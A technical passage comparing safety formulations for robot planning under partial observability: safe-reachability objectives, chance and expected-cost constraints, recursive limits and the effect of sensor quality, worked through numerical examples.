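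Wang and colleagues' second reason for preferring their objective is that designers using the other models typically reward goal states and have no direct control over the probability of reaching one. This describes a common way to set up those models, but they also let a designer constrain that probability directly. A designer can assign a cost of 1 to every run that ends outside the goal and limit the expected cost to 0.2, which is the same as requiring success with probability at least 0.8. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) similarly require a delivery robot that can see its own state to reach its target safely with probability 0.6.

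Adding such a limit to the cup problem does not change the result. The left hand misses the cup in 10% of runs and the right hand in 15%, so both meet the limit, and the left hand still has the higher reward. The formulations give different results only because the safe-reachability objective applies its thresholds after the reading.

The fourth formulation can also be applied to sets of beliefs instead of sets of states. It then gives the probability that the robot's *belief* becomes a goal belief before it becomes unsafe. This probability is 0.75 for the left hand and 1 for the right. With a bounded horizon there are only finitely many paths, so a policy is valid exactly when this probability is 1. The averaging methods and the every-path method can therefore use the same mathematics on different sets.

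The example is less convincing as evidence of a better guarantee. In 1,000 attempts, the left hand would collide about 100 times and pick up about 900 cups. The right hand would collide just as often and pick up about 850, so by choosing it the robot loses 50 cups and avoids no collisions. It does avoid the situation that follows about 250 of the left-hand attempts, in which it has reason to think that something went wrong. About 70 of those attempts really were collisions. That situation matters if somebody has to rely on the robot's belief at that moment, for instance by letting it carry on with a possibly damaged arm, but it matters less if only the number of collisions counts.

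### When the stricter requirement implies the weaker one

For a single action, safe beliefs after every observation guarantee a safe average. By the law of total probability, the chance of a collision before the reading is the weighted average of the chances after each possible reading:

$$\Pr(s_1\in U)=\sum_o\Pr(o)\,u(b^o)<\sum_o\Pr(o)\,\delta_2=\delta_2.$$

The left hand shows why the reverse fails:

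$$0.75\times0.04+0.25\times0.28=0.03+0.07=0.10.$$

The average is half the limit of 0.2, although one of the two beliefs behind it exceeds that limit.

Over several steps, the same argument needs the visit flag. Suppose a policy is valid in the model with the flag, where every flagged state counts as unsafe. Each execution path $\omega$ ends at a goal belief, and a goal belief must be safe, so it gives less than $\delta_2$ to flagged states. This total is the probability that the robot has been in an unsafe state at some point, given the observations on that path. Averaging over the paths gives

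$$\Pr(s_i\in U\text{ for some }i)=\sum_\omega\Pr(\omega)\,\Pr(s_i\in U\text{ for some }i\mid\omega)<\delta_2.$$

A valid policy for the flagged model also satisfies a chance constraint with $\Delta=\delta_2$. The constraint covers the run up to the goal belief. After that, the robot must either stop or avoid any further risk.

The proof uses only the last belief on each path. Requiring the earlier beliefs to be safe as well is a stricter condition, because later evidence can lower a high probability of failure. For example, a robot may compute at step 3 that the probability it hit a chair is above the bound, then observe at step 6 that the chair is still upright in another room. A policy that allows this can still satisfy the chance constraint, but it violates the every-path requirement.

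Whether the result carries over to an expected-cost constraint depends on how the cost is defined. If the cost is 1 when the flag is first set and 0 afterwards, without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of ever being unsafe, and the limit $d=\delta_2$ holds. If the cost is 1 for every unsafe step, it also depends on how long the robot stays unsafe. The robot that may be on the wrong side of the line for ten steps satisfies the every-path requirement at 0.2 even with the flag, but its expected cost is 1, which exceeds a limit of 0.2.

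Discounting instead lowers the cost of a late collision, so a valid policy still satisfies the cost limit, but an invalid one may satisfy it too. With $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that is certain to cross an unsafe cell at step 20, and is safe otherwise, has a discounted cost of $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. This is below a limit of 0.2, although the probability of an unsafe visit is 1. The expected cost equals the probability of a visit only when the cost is undiscounted.

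Without the flag, the implication fails. The robot that drives ten steps beside the wet strip has only safe beliefs at a threshold of 0.2, but its expected cost is five times a limit of 0.2, so the expected-cost bound is stricter in this case.

| Policy | Every belief below 0.2, no flag | Every belief below 0.2, with flag | Probability of any unsafe visit at most 0.2 | Expected unsafe steps at most 0.2 |
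|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand | fails (0.28) | fails (0.28) | passes (0.10) | passes (0.10) |
| Right hand | passes (0.10) | passes (0.10) | passes (0.10) | passes (0.10) |
| Ten steps beside the wet strip | passes (0.10) | fails (0.65) | fails (0.65) | fails (1) |
| Ten steps, perhaps on the wrong side of the line | passes (0.10) | passes (0.10) | passes (0.10) | fails (1) |

Each cell shows the quantity that its column limits. In the second and third columns, this is the quantity's highest value on any path.

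This qualifies how Wang and colleagues describe the alternatives. They group expected-cost, risk-sensitive and chance-constrained models as those that keep the "expected cost/risk" below a threshold, and contrast them with a requirement on all possible executions. They are right that the constraints in these models average over observations. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* draws a similar contrast between constrained POMDPs, which bound an expectation, and its own constraints, which must hold "always, not just on average".

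But the grouping leaves out a second difference. A chance constraint covers the whole run, while the 2018 definition of a safe belief covers one moment at a time. Wang repeats the general claim of a better safety guarantee in the thesis, again using the one-step cup problem as the example. The claim holds in models that have a visit flag or permanent unsafe states, but the wet strip is a counterexample in models with neither.

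Some chance-constrained models include one of these devices. Schmid and colleagues merge all unsafe states into one state that the system never leaves, and mention a variable equivalent to the visit flag as the alternative. In *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, the agent stops at the first risky state.

### How much a good average says about the paths

A low average cannot guarantee that every belief is safe, but it does limit how often a run can include an unsafe one. If the probability of ever being unsafe is at most $\varepsilon\delta_2$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ all beliefs on the path are safe:

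$$\Pr(s_i\in U\text{ for some }i)\le\varepsilon\delta_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pr\big(u(b_i)<\delta_2\text{ for all }i\big)\ge1-\varepsilon.$$

To see why, let $X_i$ be the robot's forecast at step $i$, meaning the probability, given its observations so far, that the run includes an unsafe visit at any time, past or future. Each new reading moves this forecast up or down, but the average change is zero. In the cup problem, the forecast for the left hand starts at 0.10 and then becomes 0.04 or 0.28, and the probability-weighted average of these is again 0.10. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game, is called a *martingale*.

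A gambler who starts with one coin, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most one chance in twenty of ever holding twenty coins. If the chance were higher, stopping at twenty would give an expected wealth above one coin, and the game would not be fair. This is the maximal inequality for martingales. For a forecast that starts at $X_0$, it states that

$$\Pr\big(X_i\ge\delta_2\text{ for some }i\big)\le\frac{X_0}{\delta_2}.$$

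The forecast is never lower than the probability that the current belief assigns to unsafe states, because a robot that is unsafe now has been unsafe at some time. So whenever the forecast stays below $\delta_2$, that probability does too. The same holds for the probability computed with the visit flag, so the result covers both versions of the safety requirement.

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta_2=0.2$, the overall probability of an unsafe visit must be at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A policy with a 1% risk over the whole run therefore keeps all its beliefs below the 20% threshold in at least 95% of runs. If the overall risk is 5%, the guarantee covers only 75% of runs. The left hand has a risk of 10%, so the inequality allows up to half of all runs to include an unsafe belief. The actual share is a quarter.

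The inequality does not limit how high those beliefs can be. A policy with a 1% risk might give 5% of runs a belief of exactly 0.2 that the robot has collided, or 1% of runs a belief of 1, which means certainty of a collision. Both cases are consistent with the same average.

A similar argument applies to the goal. Suppose a policy with a fixed end misses the goal in at most 1% of runs. Then its final belief can give the goal a probability of 0.8 or less in at most 5% of runs, because otherwise it would miss the goal in more than 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of all runs. Together, the two results imply that a policy with at most a 1% risk of any unsafe visit and at most a 1% risk of ending outside the goal satisfies the safe-reachability objective, with both tolerances at 0.2, on paths with a total probability of at least 90%.

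A bound on the average risk guarantees safety on every path only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest path. A negative reading after a left-hand grasp has probability 0.25. If that probability stayed the same and the overall collision risk were below 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the belief after a negative reading would have to be safe. But the probability of each path shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. With twenty steps and two equally likely readings at each step, every path has a probability of about one in a million, so the average risk would have to be below about one in five million to rule out an unsafe belief on all of them. A designer who needs the guarantee on every path would therefore do better to check the beliefs directly than to tighten the bound on the average.

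### What an average allows a policy to do

A bound on the average allows a policy to be unsafe on some paths, and an optimiser will use that freedom if it improves the objective. Schmid and colleagues show this in a fully observable problem with one step. One action has cost 0 and always leads to an unsafe state. The other has cost 1 and leads to a safe state with probability 0.5. The policy must minimise expected cost while being safe with probability at least 0.25.

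Always choosing the costly action would give a 50% chance of safety at a cost of 1. The optimal policy chooses each action with equal probability, which lowers the expected cost to 0.5 and gives exactly the required 25% chance of safety. In half of its runs, it chooses the action that is certain to fail.

Their delivery robot does the same on a larger scale. It must reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using as little effort as possible, and the standard policy sometimes "gives up" on the delivery because a failed run takes little effort. Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the effort spent in successful runs. In 1,000 simulations, this reduced the average effort of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7, because the robot no longer had to take long, safe routes in some runs to make up for giving up in others. Their correction still allows failures, and the failed runs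 may take a lot of effort. They recommend it where a violation is final, such as an aircraft crash, after which the fuel used no longer matters.

A valid policy for a safe-reachability objective cannot give up in this way, because each of its paths must end in a goal belief. It can still use the tolerance within each path, and it may well choose an action with a 0.19 collision probability when a safer one exists, since the objective only requires that the thresholds be met.

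Averages become more important when the robot has no model and must learn by trial and error. Most theory for constrained POMDPs assumed known transition and observation probabilities. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. To their knowledge, they give the first learning guarantees that bound both the loss of reward and the violation of the constraint after a finite number of iterations.

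Their learner does not use the full history. It remembers only the last $l$ actions and the last $l+1$ observations and treats this window as if it were the state. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly old information loses its value. Zaccaria and colleagues assume *filter stability*: if two robots have different beliefs, then take the same action and see the same observation, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by at least a fixed factor $1-\kappa$. Under this assumption, the window changes a policy's expected total reward or cost by at most

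$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error falls geometrically with the length of the window, but the constant can be large. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the total cost lies between 0 and 10, and the window must cover 11 actions for the bound to drop below 0.1. A problem with four actions and five observations has about $10^{15}$ such windows, and the basic version of the algorithm stores an entry for each. The bound may be pessimistic for a given problem, but there is still a trade-off between accuracy and memory, which Zaccaria and colleagues acknowledge.

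The learning algorithm again uses a penalty, but adjusts it automatically. At each iteration it improves the policy for the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. It then raises $\lambda$ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it if the estimated cost is below. This requires that some policy has a cost below the limit by some margin. The theorem bounds the average loss of reward and the average violation over all $K$ policies the algorithm produces. Part of each bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. The rest depends on the window, the accuracy of the cost estimates and how cautiously the designer sets the limit during learning.

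Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where the robot gets one of five readings, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and receives a penalty of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. The average loss and the average violation both approached a region around zero, and longer windows made the region smaller. In these runs, they evaluated each policy exactly to separate the effect of the window from estimation errors.

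The violation in the theorem is an average over observations, hidden states and policies. If half of the policies have an expected cost of 0.3 and the other half 0.1, their average exactly meets a limit of 0.2, and the measured violation is zero. The delivery robot from the penalty example could produce this pattern, because a penalty close to 20 makes it switch back and forth between the short cut and the depot. Zaccaria and colleagues state that their guarantees do not ensure that each policy satisfies the constraint during learning, or that the last policy performs well. The last policy is usually the one a designer would put on the robot.

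## Whether a safety bound still holds midway through a run

An expected-cost or chance constraint limits the risk as computed before the robot moves. After an observation, the robot can recompute the risk of the rest of its plan, and the result may be well above the limit. This makes no difference to a robot that plans once and follows the plan, but many robots replan as they go. A robot that applies the original limit each time it replans may reject the plan it chose at the start.

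### Two readings and one limit

Suppose a survey robot takes a reading that tells it whether the rock samples lie on open ground or beside a cliff. Both readings are equally likely. The robot then chooses one of three routes, which differ in reward and in the probability of a fall. The operator accepts a fall probability of at most 0.1.

| Reading | Reward at risk 0 | Reward at risk 0.1 | Reward at risk 0.2 |
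|---|---|---|---|
| "open ground" | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| "cliff" | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The best plan takes no risk after "open ground" and a risk of 0.2 after "cliff". Its overall risk is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which meets the limit, and its expected reward is 7.5.

If the reading is "cliff", the rest of this plan has a risk of 0.2, twice the limit, so a robot that replans with a limit of 0.1 switches to the middle route. If the reading is "open ground", the robot has an unused risk allowance of 0.1 and also switches to the middle route. Its overall risk is still 0.1, but its expected reward falls from 7.5 to 6.

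To keep to its plan, the robot would have to change the limit after each reading, to 0.2 after "cliff" and 0 after "open ground". Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove a general result of this kind for constraints on long-run averages when the agent can see its state. The policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at each later state, provided the limit there takes account of what the policy does in the other states it might have reached. For a branch with probability $p$, where the plan has average risk $r$ on the other branches and the limit at the start is $\Delta$, the adjusted limit is

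$$\frac{\Delta-(1-p)\,r}{p}.$$

The adjusted limit can be very loose for a rare reading. With $p=0.05$, $\Delta=0.1$ and no risk elsewhere, the limit is 2, so the plan could include a certain fall. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint might be "unreasonably relaxed" at unlikely states.

The adjusted limit can also be tighter than the original, as in an example Moshe Haviv published in 1996. With probability one half, a system enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the policy does. Otherwise it reaches a choice between rewards of 10 and 20 per step, and the larger reward comes with 10% of the time in bad states. The original limit on time in bad states is 12.5%. Choosing the larger reward would give an average of (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15%, so the policy must choose the smaller one.

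An agent that reaches the choice knows it has escaped the bad region. If it replans with a limit of 12.5%, it takes the larger reward, and a policy that does this breaks the original limit. The survey robot avoids this problem because it can stay within 0.1 after either reading, whereas Haviv's system cannot meet its limit in the bad region.

Chong and colleagues think the limit at the choice should be 5%, because the other branch has used up the rest of the allowed risk. They expect Haviv to object that a decision should not depend on events that can no longer happen, and they call this a legitimate concern. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a formula for the "risk-to-go" and applies it to Haviv's example to obtain a policy that stays optimal as the run proceeds.

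### A limit after every history

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Ho and colleagues, studies the problem for agents that cannot see their state. In a simplified version of the paper's main example, a rover can take a bypass, with a cost of 5 and a reward of 10, or approach a tunnel, take a reading and drive through for a reward of 12. The tunnel may contain rocks, which would damage the rover's wheels at a cost of 10. The reading is equally likely to be "rocky" or "not rocky", and the expected cost of driving through is 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "not rocky".

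With a limit of 5 on the expected cost, the best policy is to drive through regardless of the reading, because this gives a reward of 12 at an average cost of exactly 5. After a "rocky" reading, the policy still has the rover drive through at an expected cost of 8, even though a lower-cost action is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

Replanning makes the rover safer but wastes its first move. The rover approaches the tunnel because the plan has an expected reward of 12, then turns away if the reading is "rocky". In simulation, the rover that kept to its plan earned 12.00 on average, and the one that replanned earned 6.12. If the second rover had accounted for its later replanning from the start, it would have taken the bypass for 10.

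The cause is that Bellman's principle of optimality fails here. Under that principle, the rest of an optimal policy is itself optimal for the situation the agent has reached, so a planner can work backwards and solve each situation separately. In the cave, the planner cannot decide what to do after "rocky" without knowing the cost after "not rocky". Ho and colleagues stress that the failure comes from the problem itself, not from the algorithms that solve it. Forbidding random choices does not help, because the rover's policy contains none.

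Their remedy is to impose a limit after every history the policy can produce. If $d_t$ is the amount that remains after $t$ steps, then

$$d_0=\hat c,\qquad d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $\hat c$ is the limit at the start and $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$ under belief $b_t$. The division by the discount factor $\gamma$ converts the remainder into the units of the next step. At every step, the expected cost of the rest of the policy must be at most $d_t$. Approaching the tunnel costs nothing, so the rover still has a limit of 5 after either reading. Driving through after "rocky" would cost 8, which is no longer allowed, and the bypass becomes the best policy.

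With these limits, Bellman's principle holds again if the state includes both the belief and the remaining limit. The limits also remove the need for random choices. Each action that a randomising policy might take has to satisfy the limits on the histories that follow it, so the planner can keep only the most rewarding one.

The limits are still weaker than a safe-reachability objective, because the formula never uses later evidence to revise a past cost. In the cup problem, suppose a collision costs 1, the model assigns the cost when the hand moves, and the limit is 0.2. The left hand has an expected cost of 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for later steps. A negative reading then raises the belief in a collision to 0.28, but the cost has already been counted and no further cost can arise. The limit therefore allows the left hand, which has the higher reward. If the model assigned the cost after the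 reading, for being in a collision, the expected cost would be 0.28 and the left hand would exceed the limit.

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, first computes a policy that keeps the cost as low as possible. It then grows a tree from the initial belief. Each node holds a belief, the remaining limit, upper and lower bounds on reward and cost, and the number of further steps for which the limits are certain to hold. The algorithm repeats three operations:

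- It adds nodes, choosing actions and observations by a heuristic half the time and at random otherwise.
- It updates each sampled node with the most rewarding action whose cost fits the limit. If no action fits, it records the cheapest and sets the number of certain steps to zero.
- It removes nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the limit, and actions that could lead to a removed node.

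ARCS stops when the limits are certain to hold indefinitely and the bounds on reward at the root are close together. If it stops, the policy it returns satisfies every limit, but on some problems the search never stops.

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with a planner that limits the cost only at the start. They ran that planner with a single plan and with replanning at every step. Each cell below gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining limit fell below zero.

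| Problem | Limit at start, one plan | Limit at start, replanned | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 201 states | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 3,201 states | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
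| Rock sampling, 12,545 states | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |

The replanning version deducted past costs and had 300 seconds for each action, but it exceeded the limit in five of the six problems. Each new plan still limited only an average. Ho and colleagues write that replanning lowered the violation rate, but in the smallest rock-sampling problem the rate rose from 51% to 78%.

The first column shows violations of a limit that the planner did not have to meet. Its average costs were close to or below the limits it was given. In the cave, for example, the average cost was 5.19 against a limit of 5, and sampling error can explain the excess. ARCS earned less than the single plan in all six problems, by 2% in one rock-sampling problem and by more than a third in the other two. Some of that loss may come from the search. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, high enough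 to have no effect, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 14.9 on the 3,201-state problem after 300 seconds, while a standard solver without constraints guaranteed 23.9.

### Passing limits down a search tree

Planners that search during execution often penalize each unit of cost and adjust the penalty as they search, much as Zaccaria and colleagues adjust theirs during learning. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, show that using a single penalty for the whole search tree can prevent the planner from finding the best plan. In their example, the best plan takes a high-cost first action and a careful second one. A high penalty makes the search avoid the first action, and a low penalty makes it choose a second action that exceeds the cost limit.

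The algorithm gives each history its own weight on cost, which starts at the weight of the history before it. After each simulated run, it adjusts the weight at a history by comparing the estimated cost from there with the remaining limit. It computes the remaining limit with the same recursion as Ho and colleagues, using estimated costs. The weights only guide the search, so the method does not guarantee that the limit holds whenever the search is stopped.

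Stocco and colleagues tested this on a robot that must find its position in a lit area before driving to a goal. The largest safe first step towards the light is 5 units. With separate penalty weights, the planner chose that step in 82% of runs, compared with 65% for a single weight. The share of runs over the cost limit fell from 10% to 2%, and the average reward was about the same (28.0 and 30.3, with standard errors above 7). In a version of the tiger problem, the share over the limit fell from 59% to 27%, but the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. In a carbon-storage problem that allowed no cost, the two methods did about equally well, since one high penalty weight is enough there.

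These figures favour separate prices only if the methods are judged by the share of runs that exceed the limit. Stocco and colleagues state the problem as a limit on the average cost. The older method, which uses a single price, met that limit in the tiger problem, with an average cost of 0.66 against a limit of 0.9. It also earned more reward, so it did better by that standard.

The RAO* algorithm of Santana and colleagues has a chance constraint at the start, so the limits within its tree have a different purpose: they protect the average. Their recursion for execution risk implies what each branch may use. If belief $b$ has limit $\Delta$ and gives probability $u(b)$ to unsafe states, then the average risk over the next observations can be at most $\tilde\Delta=(\Delta-u(b))/(1-u(b))$. Observation $o$ can therefore have a risk of at most

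$$\Delta_o=\frac{1}{\Pr(o\mid\tilde b,a)}\Big(\tilde\Delta-\sum_{o'\ne o}\Pr(o'\mid\tilde b,a)\,\rho(\tilde b^{\,o'})\Big),$$

where $\tilde b$ is again the belief without its unsafe states and $\rho$ is the execution risk. While the search is under way, the other branches have no finished policies, so an optimistic estimate has to stand in for their risk.

In the survey robot's problem, each reading has a safe route, so the optimistic estimate is zero and each branch gets a limit of 0.2. If both branches reached that limit, the overall risk would be 0.2, twice what the operator allows. The planner must therefore check the total risk as well as each branch's own limit. A limit can also grow on the way down the tree, as it does here from 0.1 to 0.2, whereas an undiscounted limit in Ho and colleagues' scheme cannot.

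A planner can avoid checking the total by applying a stricter test to each branch. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, derive such a test for agents that can see their state. The planner can apply it to one history without knowing the rest of the policy, and any policy whose safe histories all pass meets the chance constraint. The test excludes some good policies, but on problems small enough to solve exactly, it reduced reward by a few percent on average.

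### Why the rest of a valid policy is valid

The limits in a safe-reachability objective don't need to be adjusted midway through a run. Suppose a robot has followed a valid policy $\pi$ for $i$ actions and has not yet reached a goal belief. Its belief is now $b_i$, and $\pi'$ is the rest of the policy. Adding the first $i$ steps of the run to the front of any execution path of $\pi'$ gives an execution path of $\pi$, which reaches a goal belief at some step $k$ with only safe beliefs before it. Since no goal belief has occurred so far, $k$ is greater than $i$. The beliefs $b_i,\dots,b_{k-1}$ are therefore safe and $b_k$ is a goal belief, as the objective requires of a run that starts at $b_i$. This holds for every path of $\pi'$, so $\pi'$ is valid.

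A robot that replans with the same thresholds can therefore always keep its current plan, because the rest of that plan is still a valid policy, though it may prefer another. This requires the horizon to count down with each action. A robot that allows itself five more actions at every replanning could keep choosing plans that begin by waiting, and never arrive. If the model has a visit flag, the robot also has to carry over the flag's current probability, because resetting it to zero would give the robot beside the wet strip a new risk allowance each time.

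Requiring consistency can lower the reward. Suppose the survey robot's goal is to finish a route without falling, the flag records falls, and both tolerances are 0.11, just above 0.1 because the thresholds are strict. The route with a risk of 0.2 then exceeds the tolerance after a "cliff" reading. The most rewarding valid policy takes the middle route after either reading. It earns 6 instead of 7.5, a fifth less, with the same overall risk of 0.1.

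The loss arises because extra risk increases the reward more after one reading than after the other. Going from a risk of 0.1 to 0.2 after "cliff" adds 4 to the reward, while going from 0 to 0.1 after "open ground" adds only 1. If extra risk added the same reward after both readings, an equal limit would not reduce the reward.

### When moving risk between runs is an advantage

An operator with 1,000 survey robots has good reason to prefer the original plan. Under that plan, about 500 robots get the "cliff" reading and take the riskier route, and about 100 of them fall. With a limit of 0.1 after each reading, all 1,000 take the middle route and again about 100 fall. The operator loses the same number of robots either way, but collects a total reward of about 7,500 with the original plan and 6,000 with the limit.

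Ayton and Williams argue that mission designers accept more risk in return for much more reward. They replace the fixed risk limit with one that rises with the policy's expected reward, at a decreasing rate. Their example is an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, where the best samples may lie near obstacles. A low fixed limit keeps the vehicle away from those samples, while a high one lets it approach obstacles even for samples that are only slightly better. The new limit still applies to the policy as a whole, so high reward on one branch can justify risk on an unrelated one.

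The operator's calculation assumes that the operator can keep the robots on the original plan, because robots that replan with a limit of 0.1 lose the extra reward. It also assumes that the robots get their readings independently. If they all survey the same site and get the same reading, the original plan loses no robots on half of the missions and about 200 on the other half. The middle route loses about 100 on every mission, so the averages are equal, but an insurer would need larger reserves for the original plan. An average over many robots is little help to someone who depends on a single robot, such as a passenger, whose risk is 0.2 once the reading is "cliff".

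## How sensor quality and noise make the requirement stricter

The effect of a limit that applies after each sensor reading depends on how much the readings can reveal. One way to test Wang and colleagues' claim that their objective can provide "a better guarantee of both safety and reachability" is to change only the sensors in the cup problem and keep both hands the same.

### Exchanging the sensors

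In the original problem, with both tolerances at 0.2, only the right hand is valid, and its sensor provides no information. The left hand has a better sensor, which gives a negative reading after 70% of collisions but only 20% of successful grasps.

If the right hand also gets the better sensor, the probability of a collision and a negative reading is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the probability of a successful grasp and a negative reading is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. The right hand also does nothing in 5% of attempts. If 20% of those give a negative reading, as with the old sensor, they add 0.01, so the total probability of a negative reading is 0.25. After a negative reading, the belief in a collision is 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28, the same as for the left hand. If an empty hand always gave a negative reading, which is more realistic, the belief would be 0.24, still above the limit. The robot has no other way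 to pick up the cup, so no valid policy remains.

Now suppose the engineer unplugs only the left hand's sensor. After a left-hand grasp, the robot's belief is always 0.10 for a collision and 0.90 for holding the cup. This belief meets both thresholds, so the left hand becomes valid. It also picks up more cups than the right hand.

| Left hand's sensor | Right hand's sensor | Left hand | Right hand | Valid choices |
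|---|---|---|---|---|
| informative | uninformative (the original problem) | fails (0.28) | passes (0.10) | right |
| informative | informative | fails (0.28) | fails (0.28) | none |
| unplugged | uninformative | passes (0.10) | passes (0.10) | both |
| unplugged | informative | passes (0.10) | fails (0.28) | left |

The figures in brackets are the highest beliefs in a collision. In every row, the actual collision rate is 10% for both hands, and the left hand succeeds in 90% of attempts and the right in 85%. So in the original problem, the right hand meets the requirement because its sensor cannot detect a collision. The objective constrains the robot's belief, but in this example it doesn't make a collision less likely.

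### How a worse sensor can pass

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Before the reading, the odds of a collision with the left hand are 1 to 9, and a belief of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, a reading multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that reading after a collision divided by its probability without one. With the left hand, the belief therefore stays below 0.2 if the reading's ratio is below 9/4 = 2.25. The negative reading has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so it raises the belief above 0.2.

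In general, if the predicted probability of being unsafe is $r$ before the reading, then reading $o$ leaves a safe belief exactly when

$$\frac{\Pr(o\mid\text{unsafe})}{\Pr(o\mid\text{not unsafe})}<\frac{\delta_2/(1-\delta_2)}{r/(1-r)}.$$

The engineer can lower the ratio by making the sensor miss more collisions or by making it give more false alarms:

| Collisions that give a negative reading | Successful grasps that give a negative reading | Belief in a collision after a negative reading | Left hand |
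|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.18 | valid |
| 70% | 20% | 0.28 | not valid |
| 70% | 40% | 0.16 | valid |
| 100% | 50% | 0.18 | valid |
| 100% | 20% | 0.36 | not valid |
| 1% | 0% | 1 | not valid |

Doubling the false alarms from 20% to 40% makes the left hand valid. The left hand is also valid with a sensor that detects every collision but goes off after half of all successful grasps. The sensor in the last row misses 99 in 100 collisions but never gives a false alarm. The left hand is invalid with this sensor because its rare alarms always mean that a collision has happened.

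The same holds for any policy whose actions and finishing step do not depend on the readings. Degrading a sensor by merging some of its readings or altering them at random makes each belief a weighted average of beliefs under the original sensor. An average of numbers below 0.2 is below 0.2, and an average of numbers above 0.8 is above 0.8. A valid policy of this kind therefore stays valid as its sensor gets worse, and an invalid one may become valid.

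### No information and perfect alarms

At one extreme, the sensor provides no information. The observation probabilities are then the same in every state and cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the belief after a reading equals the prediction before it. For a fixed sequence of $k$ actions that ends at the goal belief, the objective reduces to

$$\Pr(s_i\in U)<\delta_2\ \text{ for each } i\le k,\qquad \Pr(s_k\text{ is a goal state})>1-\delta_1.$$

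These are ordinary probabilities, computed before the robot moves. With a visit flag, the first condition becomes a limit on the probability of any unsafe visit, which is a chance constraint. The every-path requirement adds nothing, because all paths have the same beliefs.

At the other extreme, the sensor gives an alarm in every unsafe state and nowhere else. The belief in being unsafe is then always 0 or 1, and only 0 is below the threshold. Any action with a positive probability of entering an unsafe state before the goal belief creates a path with a belief of 1, so the objective forbids all risk. A tolerance of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.0001 have the same effect. (There are special algorithms for avoiding unsafe states with certainty.)

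When the robot beside the wet strip has an uninformative sensor and no flag, its ten-step policy is valid. With a moisture sensor on its wheels that never gives a false alarm, the policy fails at the first step, even though the route is the same.

Wang and colleagues test their method in a kitchen that lies between these extremes. The robot has four *look* actions, each of which reports whether a neighbouring cell holds an obstacle, with some false positives and false negatives. Its four *move* actions have no observation branches, so the robot gets no signal when it drives into a chair. Suppose an engineer adds a bumper that sometimes registers a collision and never gives a false alarm. To reach the cup, the robot has to cross a region where any cell may hold an obstacle. Because looking sometimes misses an obstacle, no number of looks brings the collision probability to zero. Every route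 then has a possible branch in which the bumper registers a collision, so the task has no valid policy.

With perfect perception, the same definition of a valid policy would also require the robot to reach the goal with certainty on every path. The kitchen robot's moves sometimes fail and leave it where it was. If it always knew its position, no policy would be valid at any horizon, even with a goal threshold of only 0.8, because the robot would never leave the starting cell on the path where every move fails. Wang discusses perfect perception as a case in which the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process and other methods apply.

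The two-cell robot shows the same effect with numbers. Suppose it starts in the west cell, knows this, and must raise its belief in being east above 0.7. Without a sensor, one attempt to cross raises the belief to 0.9, which meets the requirement. With the 80% sensor, no policy is valid, because the sensor could read "west" every time. No policy is valid with a perfect sensor either, because the wheels could slip on every attempt and the robot would know it was still in the west cell.

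### How rare the decisive reading can be

A reading can break the safety limit only if it is fairly unlikely. The probability of being unsafe and getting reading $o$ is $\Pr(o)\,u(b^o)$, where $u(b^o)$ is the belief in being unsafe after the reading. This joint probability cannot exceed $r$, the predicted probability of being unsafe. So if $u(b^o)\ge\delta_2$, then

$$\Pr(o)\le\frac{r}{\delta_2}.$$

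In the cup problem, the bound is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and the negative reading has probability 0.25. If the collision risk were 0.01, only readings with probability at most 0.05 could break the limit.

A small risk can still matter, because ordinary readings can form an unlikely sequence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot has cracked its gripper. A cracked gripper gives a negative reading 70% of the time and an intact gripper 20% of the time, independently at each step. Two negative readings in a row raise the belief in a crack to 0.11, and a third raises it to 0.30. About 1.1% of runs begin with three negative readings, and in most of those the gripper is intact. With an initial risk of one in a million, it takes ten negative readings in a row to raise the belief above 0.1, which happens in about one run in eight million.

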